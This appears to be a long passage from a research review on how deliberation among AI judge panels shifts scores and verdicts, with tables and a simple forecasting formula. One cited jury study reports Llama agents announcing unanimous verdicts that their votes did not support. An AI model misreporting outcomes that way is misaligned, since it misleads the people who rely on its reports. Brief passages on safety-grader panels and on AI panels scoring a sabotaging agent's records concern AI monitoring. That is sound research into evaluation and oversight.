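| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.76 → 2.32 | 0.002 | 1.281 |
| Gemma3-12B | 3.06 → 2.79 | 0.170 | 0.922 |
| Gemma3-27B | 3.50 to 3.57 throughout | 0.093 | 0.526 |
| Gemma3-4B | 3.50 → 3.61 | 0.560 | 0.600 |

The two copies of Qwen3.5-27B agreed almost perfectly and had the largest error. The two copies of Gemma3-4B hardly moved toward each other, but their average stayed close to the human average of 3.49. The two copies of Qwen3.5-9B, the remaining model, started a full point apart. Their gap fell to 0.09 after one round and then to nearly zero, yet the pair's error was 1.077, compared with 0.640 for a single copy.

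The gap between two judges' scores doesn't show which score they will settle on. If two judges give 2 and 4 and the right score is 3.5, their average of 3 is off by 0.5. If the lenient judge then gives way completely, they agree on 2, which is off by 1.5. A system that stops the discussion once the judges agree, or treats agreement as a sign of confidence, would accept that score.

Discussion also made the pair worse at ranking the texts. On essays, the rank correlation with human scores (1 means the rankings match exactly) was 0.504 for the single judge, 0.499 for the strict judge alone, and 0.424 for the strict and lenient judges after discussion. On summaries, it was 0.458 for the single judge and 0.409 for the pair. Adding a constant to every score could correct a judge that was only too strict, but it wouldn't fix the ranking.

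The human scores are only a reference, and they were high on both tasks. The lenient judge on its own had a smaller error than the single judge but ranked the texts less well. Song and colleagues suggest the lenient prompt may simply have brought the models closer to generous human markers.

### Hiding the scores

If the lenient judge lowers its score because it anchors on the strict judge's, hiding the scores should help. There is good reason to suspect anchoring. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score texts from 0 to 5, sometimes with a note saying that the text was a revision and giving its previous score, which was actually a random number below 4. The note lowered the ratings of seven models, by as much as 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the effect was tiny for some models.

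But in the experiment with strict and lenient judges, hiding the scores made the pair even harsher. Their average score fell from 2.900 to 2.767 on essays and from 3.831 to 3.667 on summaries, almost exactly what the strict judge gave when working alone. The average gap between the two judges' final scores also rose, from 0.176 to 0.385 on essays and from 0.076 to 0.224 on summaries.

Judging by these figures, the strict judge appears to have stopped making concessions. If the lenient judge still gave the higher scores on average, the strict judge's average was no higher than the pair's, so it had risen by at most 0.03 points on essays and not at all on summaries. The lenient judge still came down by at least 0.6 points on essays after reading only the strict judge's reasons. Seeing a high score may therefore have influenced the strict judge more than seeing a low score influenced the lenient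 one.

The two experiments are compatible. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested only low scores, so their results can't show whether a high score pulls a judge up. In a pair, each judge's score anchors the other's, so hiding the scores removes both the upward and the downward pull. Hiding them also removed every other number from the judges' reasons, which may have made some arguments harder to follow.

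### Does asking for evidence favour the strict judge?

One hypothesis is that the strict judge wins because faults are easier to prove than merits. Both judges had to accept only points they could verify in the text. A strict judge can quote a grammatical error or point to an unsupported claim, while a lenient judge who sees promise in an essay may have nothing as definite to quote. The rule would then make high scores harder to defend than low ones.

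The instructions for essays made this burden explicit. In later rounds, the strict judge was told that it "may" raise scores it had set too low, but the lenient judge was told to lower any high score it had given without evidence. The instructions for summaries treated the two judges more evenly, and the strict judge's advantage was smaller on that task. That fits the hypothesis, but the two tasks also differed in language, criteria and kind of text.

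A burden of proof on high scores can lower scores even without discussion. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) examined AgentReview, a system of AI reviewers for conference papers, and found that most of its scores lay between 4 and 6. This was probably because the reviewers were told to give 7 or more before the authors had replied only if the paper was exceptional.

More direct evidence comes from judges that can check the work themselves. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four models tools to inspect files, query databases and run code, and asked them whether another AI agent had completed its task. They then added a false note saying that an expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. On four of the five sets of tasks, notes alleging failure overturned more correct verdicts than notes alleging success.

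The exception was a set of software repairs, on which the agents had often run tests that passed. Brown and colleagues suggest that a passing test may be harder to dismiss than weaker evidence of success, although the models may also have seen these well-known tasks during training. If the tests are the reason, asking for evidence would favour whichever side has something concrete to show, whether strict or lenient.

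Other results from the same experiment count against the hypothesis. When the note led the two Claude judges to abandon a correct verdict, they had usually investigated and reached the right conclusion before deferring to the supposed expert (67% of such cases for one judge and 75% for the other). Something other than the ease of proving a fault must therefore have moved them. Notes that said "definitely" had more effect than notes that said "might", so the strict judge in a pair may win because it sounds more certain.

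Designers can also require critics to give evidence. In Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues' *ReviewerToo* (2025), a final AI reviewer checks the other reviewers' claims against the paper and discards those it can't support, partly to avoid being swayed by overly negative reviews. Its decisions matched the real accept-or-reject decisions on 81.8% of 1,963 conference papers, compared with 75.1% for a majority vote of the AI reviewers. The final reviewer also did more than check facts, so the gain may have other causes. A better test of the hypothesis would require supporting quotations from only the strict judge in one condition and only the lenient judge in another.

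### Roles as a guide to the direction

When one strict judge is paired with one lenient judge, their roles predict the average direction of the shift better than the pair's initial lean or the model's usual score does. Average scores fell after deliberation on both essays and summaries. The first judgements averaged about 3.15 on essays and 3.95 on summaries, both above the middle of the scale, so group polarization would have raised them. A return to the single judge's usual score would have raised the essay scores and left the summary scores almost unchanged. The majority view can't predict the direction either, because two judges who disagree have no majority.

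The judges' roles predict the shift less reliably for any particular model. Gemma3-4B pairs did not become harsher, and Gemma3-27B pairs barely changed. None of the six models was among the strongest available in 2026, so stronger judges may respond differently.

Some role prompts almost decide the verdict in advance. Sahu and colleagues included a "critical" reviewer inclined to reject and a "permissive" one inclined to accept, both using the model gpt-oss-120b. The critical reviewer matched the real decisions on 53.6% of papers, and the permissive one on 46.8%. About 54.5% of the papers had been rejected, so rejecting everything would match about 54.5% of decisions and accepting everything about 45.5%. The two reviewers' votes therefore reflected their instructions and gave very little information about the papers.

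Role prompts matter much less when a capable judge can check the answer. In *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), small models compared students' answers with a reference solution. When Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B gave quick verdicts, strict and lenient personas changed their accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points. But the lenient persona lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 86.8% to 76.6%, and when Phi-4-mini reasoned at length, the strict persona lowered its accuracy from 87.6% to 75.7%. Laddha and colleagues think that Llama was accepting wrong answers and Phi-4-mini was doubting right ones.

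A model's default severity can matter as much as its assigned role. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models marked 977 Brazilian practice essays without strict or lenient roles. The harshest and most generous models differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, or 22% of the range. In the Korean experiment, the strict and lenient prompts separated judges by about 21% of the range on average. A harsh model in the lenient role could therefore give lower scores than a generous model in the strict role.

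A pair's error can depend on which model is the strict judge and which is the lenient one. With Qwen3.5-9B as the strict judge and Gemma3-27B as the lenient one, the pair's error on essays was 1.143. With the roles reversed, it was 0.746. Neither arrangement did as well as Gemma3-27B alone, which had an error of 0.528.

The number of judges in each role can also affect a panel's score before deliberation begins. *ProofAgent Harness* (Bousetouane, 2026) describes a tool for testing AI agents whose default jury has a rigorous juror, a lenient juror and a contrarian who looks for hidden failures. The panel's score is the median of their scores. If the three give 5, 9 and 6 out of 10, the result is 6, and it would still be 6 if the lenient juror gave 10. As long as the lenient juror scores highest, the panel's score comes from one of the two stricter jurors. Someone comparing this median with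 a single neutral judge's score could therefore mistake the effect of the jury's composition for an effect of debate.

Opposed roles can work better when a separate judge sets the score. In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, a critic and a defender argue before such a judge. The system's agreement with human labels was 0.57 without debate, 0.73 after three rounds, and 0.72 after five. The judge can side with either debater, and neither has to give way for the panel to reach a verdict.

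Another approach is to give judges expertise instead of a stance. *LLM Agents at the Roundtable* creates evaluators suited to the topic and the student's level, such as a middle-school teacher for an eighth-grader's essay, so that they don't apply standards that are too strict or too lenient. Such roles don't specify which way a judge should lean, so they are less useful for predicting which way the panel will shift.

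## What happens when AI panels judge blame, guilt and moral permission?

Discussion makes AI panels more accepting of some harmful acts and less accepting of others. The clearest pattern is in dilemmas about directly harming one person to save several, where groups of identical models found the harm more acceptable than single models did. In everyday disputes, the direction of the shift depended on which models took part and who spoke first. In a simulated murder trial, the jurors changed their votes so rarely that nearly every jury hung.

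### Harming one person to save several

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues gave six models a standard set of moral dilemmas. In the "personal" dilemmas, someone directly harms a person for the greater good, for example by pushing one person to their death to save five. In the "impersonal" ones, the harm is less direct, as when someone flips a switch that kills one person and saves many. The models rated how acceptable the act was from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. In one condition, a model rated the act alone. In the other, two or three copies of the same model discussed the case for six rounds, aiming for consensus, and then each gave a private rating.

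Groups rated personal harm as more acceptable than single models did. The estimated difference was 0.594 in log-odds, so the odds of a rating at or above any given point were e^0.594, or about 1.8, times as high in groups. If a single model gave a rating of 4 or more 30% of the time, a group member would do so about 44% of the time. Ratings of impersonal dilemmas did not change significantly. Keshmirian and colleagues give similar estimates on a later conference poster, 0.635 for personal dilemmas and −0.023 for impersonal ones.

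This is a shift toward leniency, because a higher rating means the harmful act was judged more acceptable. It is also opposite to the models' initial leaning. On personal dilemmas, average solo ratings ranged from 2.66 for GPT-4.1 to 3.56 for QwQ, so all six models started on the "unacceptable" side of neutral. Group polarization would have made them condemn the acts more strongly.

In one discussion that Keshmirian and colleagues reproduce, two agents consider a case in which an enemy doctor will kill both of a parent's children unless the parent hands over one of them. The first agent rated handing over a child 2, and the second, after reading this, rated it 3. Their next ten ratings rose from 4 to 6, and their final private ratings were 7 and 6. Compromise alone would have left them between 2 and 3, but each kept adding reasons to excuse the parent, such as coercion and the wish to save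 at least one child. Persuasive-arguments theory is consistent with this if most of the arguments the agents had not yet shared were excuses.

In the main comparison, single models answered only once, while group members wrote six contributions before giving their final ratings, so some of the shift could come from thinking for longer. But longer thinking doesn't always raise ratings. According to the poster, ratings rose by 0.29 in pairs of identical models and fell by 0.30 in pairs of different models.

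### Acts and omissions

Keshmirian and colleagues also separated harmful actions from harmful omissions, such as keeping quiet about a betrayal by a friend's partner to preserve their relationship. The table gives the difference in log-odds between groups and single models. Positive numbers mean groups were more accepting.

| Model | Main dilemmas | Harmful actions | Harmful omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
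| Gemma 3 | +1.65 | no clear change | −1.05 |
| Qwen3 | +1.23 | +1.59 | +0.47 (borderline) |
| Llama 3.3 | +0.80 | no clear change | no clear change |
| QwQ | +0.69 | +1.59 | no clear change |
| Qwen2.5 | +0.68 | −1.23 | +0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | +0.57 (groups of three only) | no clear change | −1.92 |

All six models became more accepting on the main dilemmas, but three became less accepting of either actions or omissions. GPT-4.1 groups were more willing than a single copy of the model to excuse someone who harmed one person to save others, but much less willing to excuse someone who let harm happen. A forecast that a panel will become "more permissive" must therefore specify the kind of behavior being judged. The figures for actions may contain a copying error, because the published estimates, standard errors and test statistics for Qwen3 and QwQ are identical.

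The agents' instructions could also reverse the direction of the shift. In another experiment on the poster, Keshmirian and colleagues told some agents to judge by moral duties and others to judge by overall outcomes. Pairs of duty-based agents accepted harm more than they had in the first round (+0.38), while pairs with one agent of each kind accepted it less (−0.32). The duty-based pairs moved away from the position they shared, so a forecaster who relied on their assigned views would have predicted the wrong direction.

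### Do human groups shift for the same reason?

Human groups also become more willing to accept harm for the greater good. They may care more about consequences, care less about moral rules, or become less reluctant to act. *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* (Rokosz, Białek and colleagues, 2025) used a computational model to separate these explanations. According to Keshmirian and colleagues' summary, only sensitivity to consequences increased.

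To compare AI groups with human ones, Keshmirian and colleagues used scenarios that varied whether acting led to the best outcome and whether it broke a moral rule. When they pooled the six models, groups became more favourable only to acts that had the best outcome and broke no rule, which resembles the human pattern. Individual models differed. GPT-4.1 groups changed only on acts that broke a rule for a better outcome, and that change was barely significant (p = 0.049). Llama 3.3 groups became more favourable to some choices with the worst outcomes.

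A second questionnaire, which measures impartial concern for everyone separately from willingness to use harm as a means, gave confusing results. The paper reports that impartial concern rose in groups overall, but its figures for individual models show three significant falls and no significant rise. Willingness to harm rose significantly in five of the six models. The paper and the poster also describe some models differently. One calls GPT-4.1 a rule-follower that makes exceptions, and the other calls it an impartial utilitarian. The evidence for the shift on personal dilemmas is much stronger than the evidence for any explanation of it.

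The wording of the arguments doesn't settle the question either. Software that labels emotions in text classified 39% of solo arguments as expressing disgust, but only 19% of group arguments. This seems similar to an earlier human study, which linked the shift in groups to lower anxiety. But a calmer tone could result from accepting the harm rather than cause it.

### Blame in everyday disputes

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, used the 1,000 disputes that had most divided commenters on the Reddit forum that Wan and colleagues used. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated the disputes in pairs for up to four rounds, stopping as soon as they agreed. The models could blame the poster, the other party, both or neither, or say they needed more information.

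In the first format, both models answered at the same time and then read each other's verdict and reasons. The last column of the table is calculated from the reported rates and covers only disputes where the models' first verdicts differed, since the others ended immediately.

| Model | Partner | Changed its verdict, all disputes | Changed its verdict, after initial disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
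| GPT-4.1 | Gemini | 0.6% | 1% |
| GPT-4.1 | Claude | 3.1% | 9% |
| Claude | GPT-4.1 | 28.2% | 83% |
| Claude | Gemini | 34.1% | about 70% |
| Gemini | Claude | 33.3% | about 70% |
| Gemini | GPT-4.1 | 41.2% | 89% |

GPT-4.1 hardly ever changed its verdict, so its first verdicts largely determined the results of its debates. It began by blaming only the other party in 79% to 85% of disputes, while Claude and Gemini did so in 51% to 56%. When GPT-4.1 debated Gemini, the two models' first verdicts blamed only the other party 68% of the time on average. Both models ended with that verdict in about 71% of all disputes, an estimate based on how often GPT-4.1 held it without winning agreement. A sixth of the debates ended without agreement, so the share among resolved disputes was about 86%.

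That shift is lenient toward the person who posted the story and harsh toward the other party. As with the moral dilemmas, the direction of the shift depends on whose conduct the panel is judging.

The direction of Gemini's changes also depended on which model it debated. Its most common change was from blaming the poster to blaming only the other party when it debated GPT-4.1, and to blaming both when it debated Claude. Someone who knew only that Gemini tended to blame the poster and often changed its verdict could have predicted that its verdicts would become milder, but not which verdict it would most often switch to.

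Part of Gemini's change came before it had read anything from a partner. It blamed only the other party in 27% of disputes when working alone with an ordinary prompt, and in about 51% in the first round of a debate. After debates with GPT-4.1, the share was about 44 percentage points higher than in its ordinary solo verdicts, but more than half of that rise came from the debate prompt. The other two models were steadier, and GPT-4.1's share rose from about 76% to between 79% and 85%.

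Sachdeva and van Nuenen also changed the models' instructions. By default, the models had to put the correct verdict ahead of consensus. When the two goals had equal weight, all three models changed their verdicts more often, and the share of debates between GPT-4.1 and Gemini that ended without agreement fell from 17.4% to 7.3%. When each model had to try to convince its partner, that share rose to 23.9%. GPT-4.1 still changed its verdicts less often than the others when consensus had more weight.

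A model can change its verdict often and still fail to reach agreement. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, changed its verdict in up to 45% of disputes, sometimes to one that still didn't match its partner's. It failed to agree with its partners in 28% to 31% of disputes.

### Who speaks first

In the second format, the models took turns, so the second speaker read the first speaker's verdict before giving its own. This made GPT-4.1 one of the most compliant models. It agreed immediately in nearly 90% of disputes when Claude spoke first, while Claude agreed immediately in only about 40% when GPT-4.1 spoke first.

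When neither GPT-4.1 nor Claude could see the other's answer, they agreed immediately 66% of the time. When one model read the other's opening verdict before answering, GPT-4.1 moved toward Claude's verdict, while Claude may have moved away from GPT-4.1's. The instructions also differed between the two formats, so reading the other verdict may not explain the whole difference.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen measured these tendencies with a statistical model in which each influence multiplies the odds of choosing a verdict:

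| Influence on the odds of a verdict | GPT-4.1 | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this verdict in the last round | × 8.31 | × 4.39 | × 2.76 |
| Another model has just given it in this round | × 9.20 | × 1.03 | × 5.21 |
| Another model gave it in an earlier round | × 1.30 | × 1.47 | × 0.99 |

Suppose GPT-4.1 finds two verdicts equally plausible. If it speaks second, it adopts its partner's verdict with probability 9.20 / (9.20 + 1), or 90%. If both models first answer at the same time and disagree, it then keeps its own verdict with probability 8.31 / (8.31 + 1.30), or 86%. The same model can therefore appear to follow its partner or resist it, depending on whether it reads the partner's verdict before or after giving its own.

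When three models took turns, speaking order affected their verdicts as well as how quickly they agreed. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude third, over 70% of disputes ended with the panel blaming only the other party. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. In panels that take turns, only the first speaker gives its opening verdict before hearing from the others, so counting later speakers' opening verdicts as initial judgements would hide much of the shift.

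Each debate was run only once, so individual disputes could turn out differently on another run. All three models are also older and answer without extended reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.2 showed yet another pattern, rarely changing its verdict in simultaneous debates and not following earlier speakers when the models took turns. A speaking-order effect found in one model may therefore be absent in another.

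### Twelve jurors who wouldn't move

In the film *12 Angry Men* (1957), a jury first votes eleven to one to convict, and the lone dissenter gradually persuades the others to acquit. *12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026) recreated this jury with twelve AI agents, each given the personality of one of the film's jurors. GPT-4o played all twelve jurors in nine runs, and Llama 4 Scout played them all in the other nine. Of the 18 juries, 17 hung and one acquitted.

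Ersoz ran each model three times under each of three conditions. In two conditions, the prompt assigned the jurors the film's starting votes, and in one of these it also told them to weigh all the evidence fairly and not cling to their first instinct. In the third, the jurors chose their own starting votes. The table gives the average number of vote changes per run.

| Condition | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
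|---|---|---|
| Assigned votes | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Assigned votes, with the instruction to be open-minded | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| No assigned votes | 0.7 | 3.3 |

The only acquittal came from a Llama jury that chose its own starting votes. It took six vote changes, so at least six jurors must have favoured acquittal at the first vote, whereas only one did in the film.

Twelve runs began with a vote of eleven to one for conviction, so only the dissenter had to change their vote for the jury to convict. In human juries, such a large initial majority nearly always wins. None of these twelve juries convicted, so predicting the verdict from the initial majority would have failed in all twelve runs.

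With so few changes, there was little shift to predict. One changed vote in a jury of twelve alters the share of guilty votes by about 8 percentage points, and two changes in opposite directions cancel out. For a panel like this, a forecaster has to estimate whether any judge will change its vote before estimating the direction of the shift. The votes will most likely stay close to where they started.

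The setup probably made the jurors more stubborn. Their personalities stayed in the prompt throughout, and the prompt described one juror as absolutely certain of the defendant's guilt and the dissenter as unshakeable in his commitment to justice. A juror who refused to change position may have been following instructions, as with the assigned beliefs in Carro and colleagues' experiment. Ersoz also stopped a run after three consecutive votes without a change. Those votes were twelve turns apart, so each juror spoke only about three times on average during the supposed deadlock.

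Llama jurors also sometimes announced a unanimous verdict that the votes did not support, and even wrote an ending to the story. Ersoz avoided this problem by polling each juror separately.

### Does safety training make jurors rigid?

Ersoz attributes GPT-4o's rigidity to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and which developers use partly to make models safer. On this hypothesis, GPT-4o had more RLHF than Llama 4 Scout and learned to hold its position. The experiment can't establish this. OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained GPT-4o, as Ersoz acknowledges, and the two models also differ in developer, data and design, any of which could explain the result.

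More runs of the same two models wouldn't solve the problem, because there would still be only one model for each supposed level of training. They would only give a better estimate of how GPT-4o differs from Llama 4 Scout. The verdicts are almost no evidence of a difference, because only one of the 18 runs ended in acquittal, and by chance that run would be Llama's half the time. The vote changes are better evidence that the models differed here, since the three Llama runs with the open-minded instruction had 5, 5 and 8 changes, while GPT-4o averaged one.

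Even that difference may not apply elsewhere. Copies of GPT-4o often changed their answers in Hao and colleagues' experiment, so the model isn't rigid in every setting. GPT-4.1's reversal when the speaking order changed is another reason to doubt that rigidity is a fixed trait. To test the hypothesis, researchers would need to compare versions of one model that differed only in how much of this training they received, using several cases and not giving the models personalities that dictate a verdict.

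### Other AI juries

The largest collection of AI jurors' decisions doesn't show how deliberation shifts verdicts, because the jurors never deliberated. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, collected 432,000 decisions from 20 models on 500 invented criminal cases, with and without a statement from the defendant. The statements were meant to win sympathy, but they made the average verdict harsher for 15 of the 20 models. Most of these effects were small, and all the averages changed by less than 0.6 on a severity scale from 0 to 15. Some jurors treated remorse as an admission of guilt. If arguments from other jurors can backfire in the same way, counting the arguments for each side won't always predict which way a panel shifts.

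*Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law* (Steging, van Leeuwen and Zbiegień, 2026) tested deliberation on legal questions. Deliberation performed about the same overall as a single model, but the answers differed significantly, and each approach solved some cases that the other got wrong.

In a mock trial at the University of North Carolina in October 2025, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok deliberated over a fictional robbery and unanimously acquitted the defendant, according to UNC School of Law. A judge had convicted the defendant in the real case that inspired the trial, and the professor who designed the trial had worked on the defense in that case. This is only an anecdote, and the school's account doesn't give the models' votes before they deliberated, so they could have favored acquittal from the start.

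## Can the direction be forecast before the panel deliberates?

When judges choose between two verdicts and one starts well ahead, a forecaster can predict the direction of the shift with some confidence. In closer cases, the direction also depends on how easily judges switch from each verdict to the other, which varies so much between models and prompts that it has to be measured. Researchers have tested a few predictors on panels not used to fit them, but these mostly predicted whether the judges would agree and seldom which way they would move.

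### A formula with a tipping point

A simple forecast needs three quantities. Let x be the share of judges whose first verdict is harsh. Let u be the chance that a lenient judge switches to harsh in one round when all the other judges are harsh, and let s be the chance that a harsh judge switches to lenient in one round when all the others are lenient. The formula that follows is an untested illustration made for this report, and it is much simpler than a real panel.

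Suppose influence grows with the square of the opposing faction's share, so a faction twice as large is four times as persuasive. A lenient judge then switches with probability ux², and a harsh judge with probability s(1 − x)². Lenient judges make up a share 1 − x of the panel and harsh judges a share x, so the expected change in x over one round is

(1 − x)ux² − xs(1 − x)² = x(1 − x)[ux − s(1 − x)]

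Unless the panel is unanimous, x(1 − x) is positive, so the direction depends only on the part in square brackets. That part is zero when

x = s / (u + s)

This is the tipping point. A panel that starts above it should become harsher, and one that starts below it should become more lenient.

If judges move equally easily in both directions, the tipping point is 50% and the majority grows. A leniency asymmetry makes s larger than u, which puts the tipping point above 50%. In Edwards's model, a jury of twelve with seven votes for guilt is equally likely to convict or acquit, so the tipping point is seven twelfths, or 58%, which requires s to be 1.4 times u. For safety graders, setting u and s to the rates at which Hu and Qu's models switched to "unsafe" (0.753) and to "safe" (0.168) gives a tipping point of 18%.

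The table shows the expected change in the harsh share after one round, in percentage points.

| Harsh first votes | Equal ease (u = s = 0.5) | Leniency asymmetry (u = 0.5, s = 0.7) | Safety graders (u = 0.753, s = 0.168) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −3.6 | −5.2 | −0.7 |
| 30% | −4.2 | −7.1 | +2.3 |
| 50% | 0 | −2.5 | +7.3 |
| 70% | +4.2 | +2.9 | +10.0 |
| 90% | +3.6 | +3.4 | +5.9 |

The safety panels to worry about start with between 18% and 50% of their judges voting "unsafe". That minority grows during deliberation and can eventually overturn the "safe" verdict. Above 50%, the verdict is already "unsafe", so further movement in that direction doesn't change it.

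The squared term matters a great deal. If influence is only proportional to the opposing faction's share, the expected change is

x(1 − x)(u − s)

and there is no tipping point. The panel moves toward whichever verdict is easier to reach, whatever its initial lean. If u and s are equal, no movement is expected in either direction. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) describes a model by Choi and colleagues with this last property. Identical agents give every neighbour's answer equal weight, and on average debate neither helps nor hurts.

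The formula models the panel one round at a time, whereas a social decision scheme predicts the verdict directly from the first votes. The formula also differs from Okawa's equation, in which a judge's bias affects that judge even when nobody disagrees.

AI groups may follow either pattern. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) modelled large populations of agents that meet in pairs and choose between two words. For most combinations of model and word pair, one or both of the two possible agreements were stable. If only one is stable, the group's starting point makes no lasting difference, as in the proportional formula with unequal ease, but if both are, the starting point can decide which word the group agrees on.

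### How fast does influence grow with numbers?

Panels that deliberated fit the squared rule better than the proportional one. In Carro and colleagues' panels of three, a judge in the minority was opposed by both of the other judges, while a judge in the majority was opposed by one of the other two. The proportional rule therefore predicts that majority judges switch half as often as minority judges, and the squared rule predicts a quarter as often.

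| | Minority judges who switched | Majority judges, if proportional | Majority judges, if squared | Majority judges, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No consensus required | 25.1% | 12.6% | 6.3% | 8.2% |
| Consensus required | 53.8% | 26.9% | 13.5% | 5.1% |

Requiring a consensus made the majority's advantage even greater than the squared rule predicts. The comparison is rough because these rates cover three rounds of discussion, while the rule describes one.

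*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) examined groups of three agents that began split two to one and became unanimous after debate. The final answer matched the initial majority's on 73% to 83% of questions, depending on the model. If each agent were equally likely to persuade the others, the majority would already win two-thirds of the time, so these rates are weaker evidence of majority influence than they seem.

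The squared rule predicts that the original majority in a two-to-one split wins 75% of the time. Suppose agents change their answers one at a time. The dissenter switches at a rate of 1 and the two majority agents at ¼ each, or ½ together, so the dissenter switches first two times out of three. Otherwise, a majority agent switches and the original majority becomes the minority. If P is the majority's chance of winning, the original majority's chance is now 1 − P. Therefore P = 2/3 + (1 − P)/3, which gives P = 3/4. These questions had known answers, so some majorities may have won because they were right, but the original majority was also the most common source of wrong unanimous answers.

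Hu and Qu's results with scripted safety peers suggest a different curve. When one of six peers said "unsafe", the share of its "safe" verdicts that Qwen2.5-7B changed was 23 percentage points higher than when none did. When all six said it, the share was 85 points higher. The first increase would be about 14 points if influence were proportional to the number of peers saying "unsafe", and about 2 if it were proportional to the square of that number. If safety graders respond this strongly to a single "unsafe" verdict in a live discussion, the panel's initial lean will matter less than the formula with a tipping point implies.

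The formula also assumes that only proportions matter, so two opponents out of ten have the same influence as twenty out of a hundred. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* is consistent with this, since ten unanimous participants often had no more effect than five. But Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, found that the absolute number had a large effect. They told each agent, running a small Mistral model, how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post. Agents shared the post at most 1% of the time when 2 out of 10 accounts had shared it, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 out of 100 had.

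The way a prompt presents the votes can change how reliably a model follows the majority. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) tested six models. All of them always followed a three-to-one majority, but GPT-4o became less likely to follow a slight majority as the group grew. This decline disappeared when the prompt gave the vote count, so GPT-4o had apparently been misreading long lists of opinions. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) found that changing the social setting, for example by telling models that other group members would see their votes, could also affect conformity.

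### How reliable is the 18% figure?

The tipping point of 18% comes from pooling six models that behaved very differently. The same calculation for each of the four models with enough cases in both directions gives:

| Model | Switched to "unsafe" (u) | Switched to "safe" (s) | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.994 | 0.016 | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.000 | 0.184 | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.991 | 0.956 | 49% |
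| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.105 | 0.172 | 62% |

An evenly split panel of Llama judges should therefore become harsher, and one of Qwen2.5-32B judges should become slightly more lenient. The tipping point also depends on how influence grows with the opposing share. With the pooled rates, it rises to 32% if influence grows as the share raised to the power of 3, and falls to 5% if the exponent is 1.5.

The rates u and s came from tests with scripted peers who all gave the same verdict and no reasons. These rates are supposed to measure the effect of unanimous opposition, but live judges also argue, and one side may have better arguments. Hu and Qu also point out that the two rates cover different mixtures of items and models, so the difference between the rates partly reflects those mixtures.

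In at least one live discussion, judges showed no general shift toward "unsafe". Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, had three small models from different developers discuss records of an AI agent's work and agree on a suspicion score from 0 to 10. Discussion made the scores more accurate when the agent was sabotaging its task, and the average agreed score for a harmless record never exceeded 2.8.

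### Forecasts tested on new panels

A formula can describe past discussions well and still fail to predict new ones. Pokharel and Dantu (2026) give an example in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*. In their formula, each agent moves partly toward its neighbour's answer and partly toward a hidden "anchor", a belief of its own that the researchers infer from how its answers change. In their experiment, three copies of a model diagnosed ten medical cases over five rounds and repeated each case three times.

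The formula explained 61% to 86% of the variation in how answers changed, depending on the model, when it was fitted to discussions that had already happened. The researchers then fitted it to two runs of each case and used it to predict the third. It explained 44% of the variation for Llama 3.1 70B but only 8% for Qwen3-32B, and for gpt-oss-20b it did worse than always predicting the average change. The Llama result came from new runs of the same cases, so it doesn't show that an anchor measured on one case predicts how answers change in another.

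Okawa successfully predicted how mixed panels would vote. This comes closer to forecasting the direction, because the final balance could favour either option. But Okawa had added most of the bias, whereas someone forecasting real verdicts would have to discover it.

Baumann and Starnini predicted the behaviour of networks of 1,000 agents from separate measurements of single agents. Their predictions closely matched full simulations, including how many agents had to share a post at the start for it to reach at least half the network. Predictions that ignored the number of accounts each agent followed were often badly wrong. This is good evidence that individual responses can predict group behaviour. However, agents could not undo a share, so the number of sharers could only rise, and the experiment did not test whether the direction of a shift can be forecast.

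Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, measured how far each of five models moved toward a group arguing in ordinary prose, then ran discussions among six copies of each model. The measurements correctly predicted which models' copies would converge. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had moved noticeably toward the group, and their copies ended close together. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max had hardly moved, and their copies stayed far apart. Across sixteen models, the correlation between the measurement and the final spread of opinions was −0.70.

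Ranking the groups by how far a model moved toward one neighbour's numerical opinion gave the wrong order. DeepSeek moved the furthest of the five models on that test and Claude the least. A forecaster estimating u and s should therefore measure them with several peers who give reasons, as in the real panel. Hu and Qu's scripted rates might not even rank models correctly for live discussion.

Yang's main test concerned convergence, but another part of the same work does bear on direction. For judges who give ratings on a scale, it suggests a different forecast:

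D = κ(p − m)

Here m is the average first rating, p is the model's usual rating, and κ (between 0 and 1) is the strength of the pull toward p. If a panel's first severity ratings average 4, the model's usual rating is 7 and κ is 0.2, the panel should end 0.6 points harsher.

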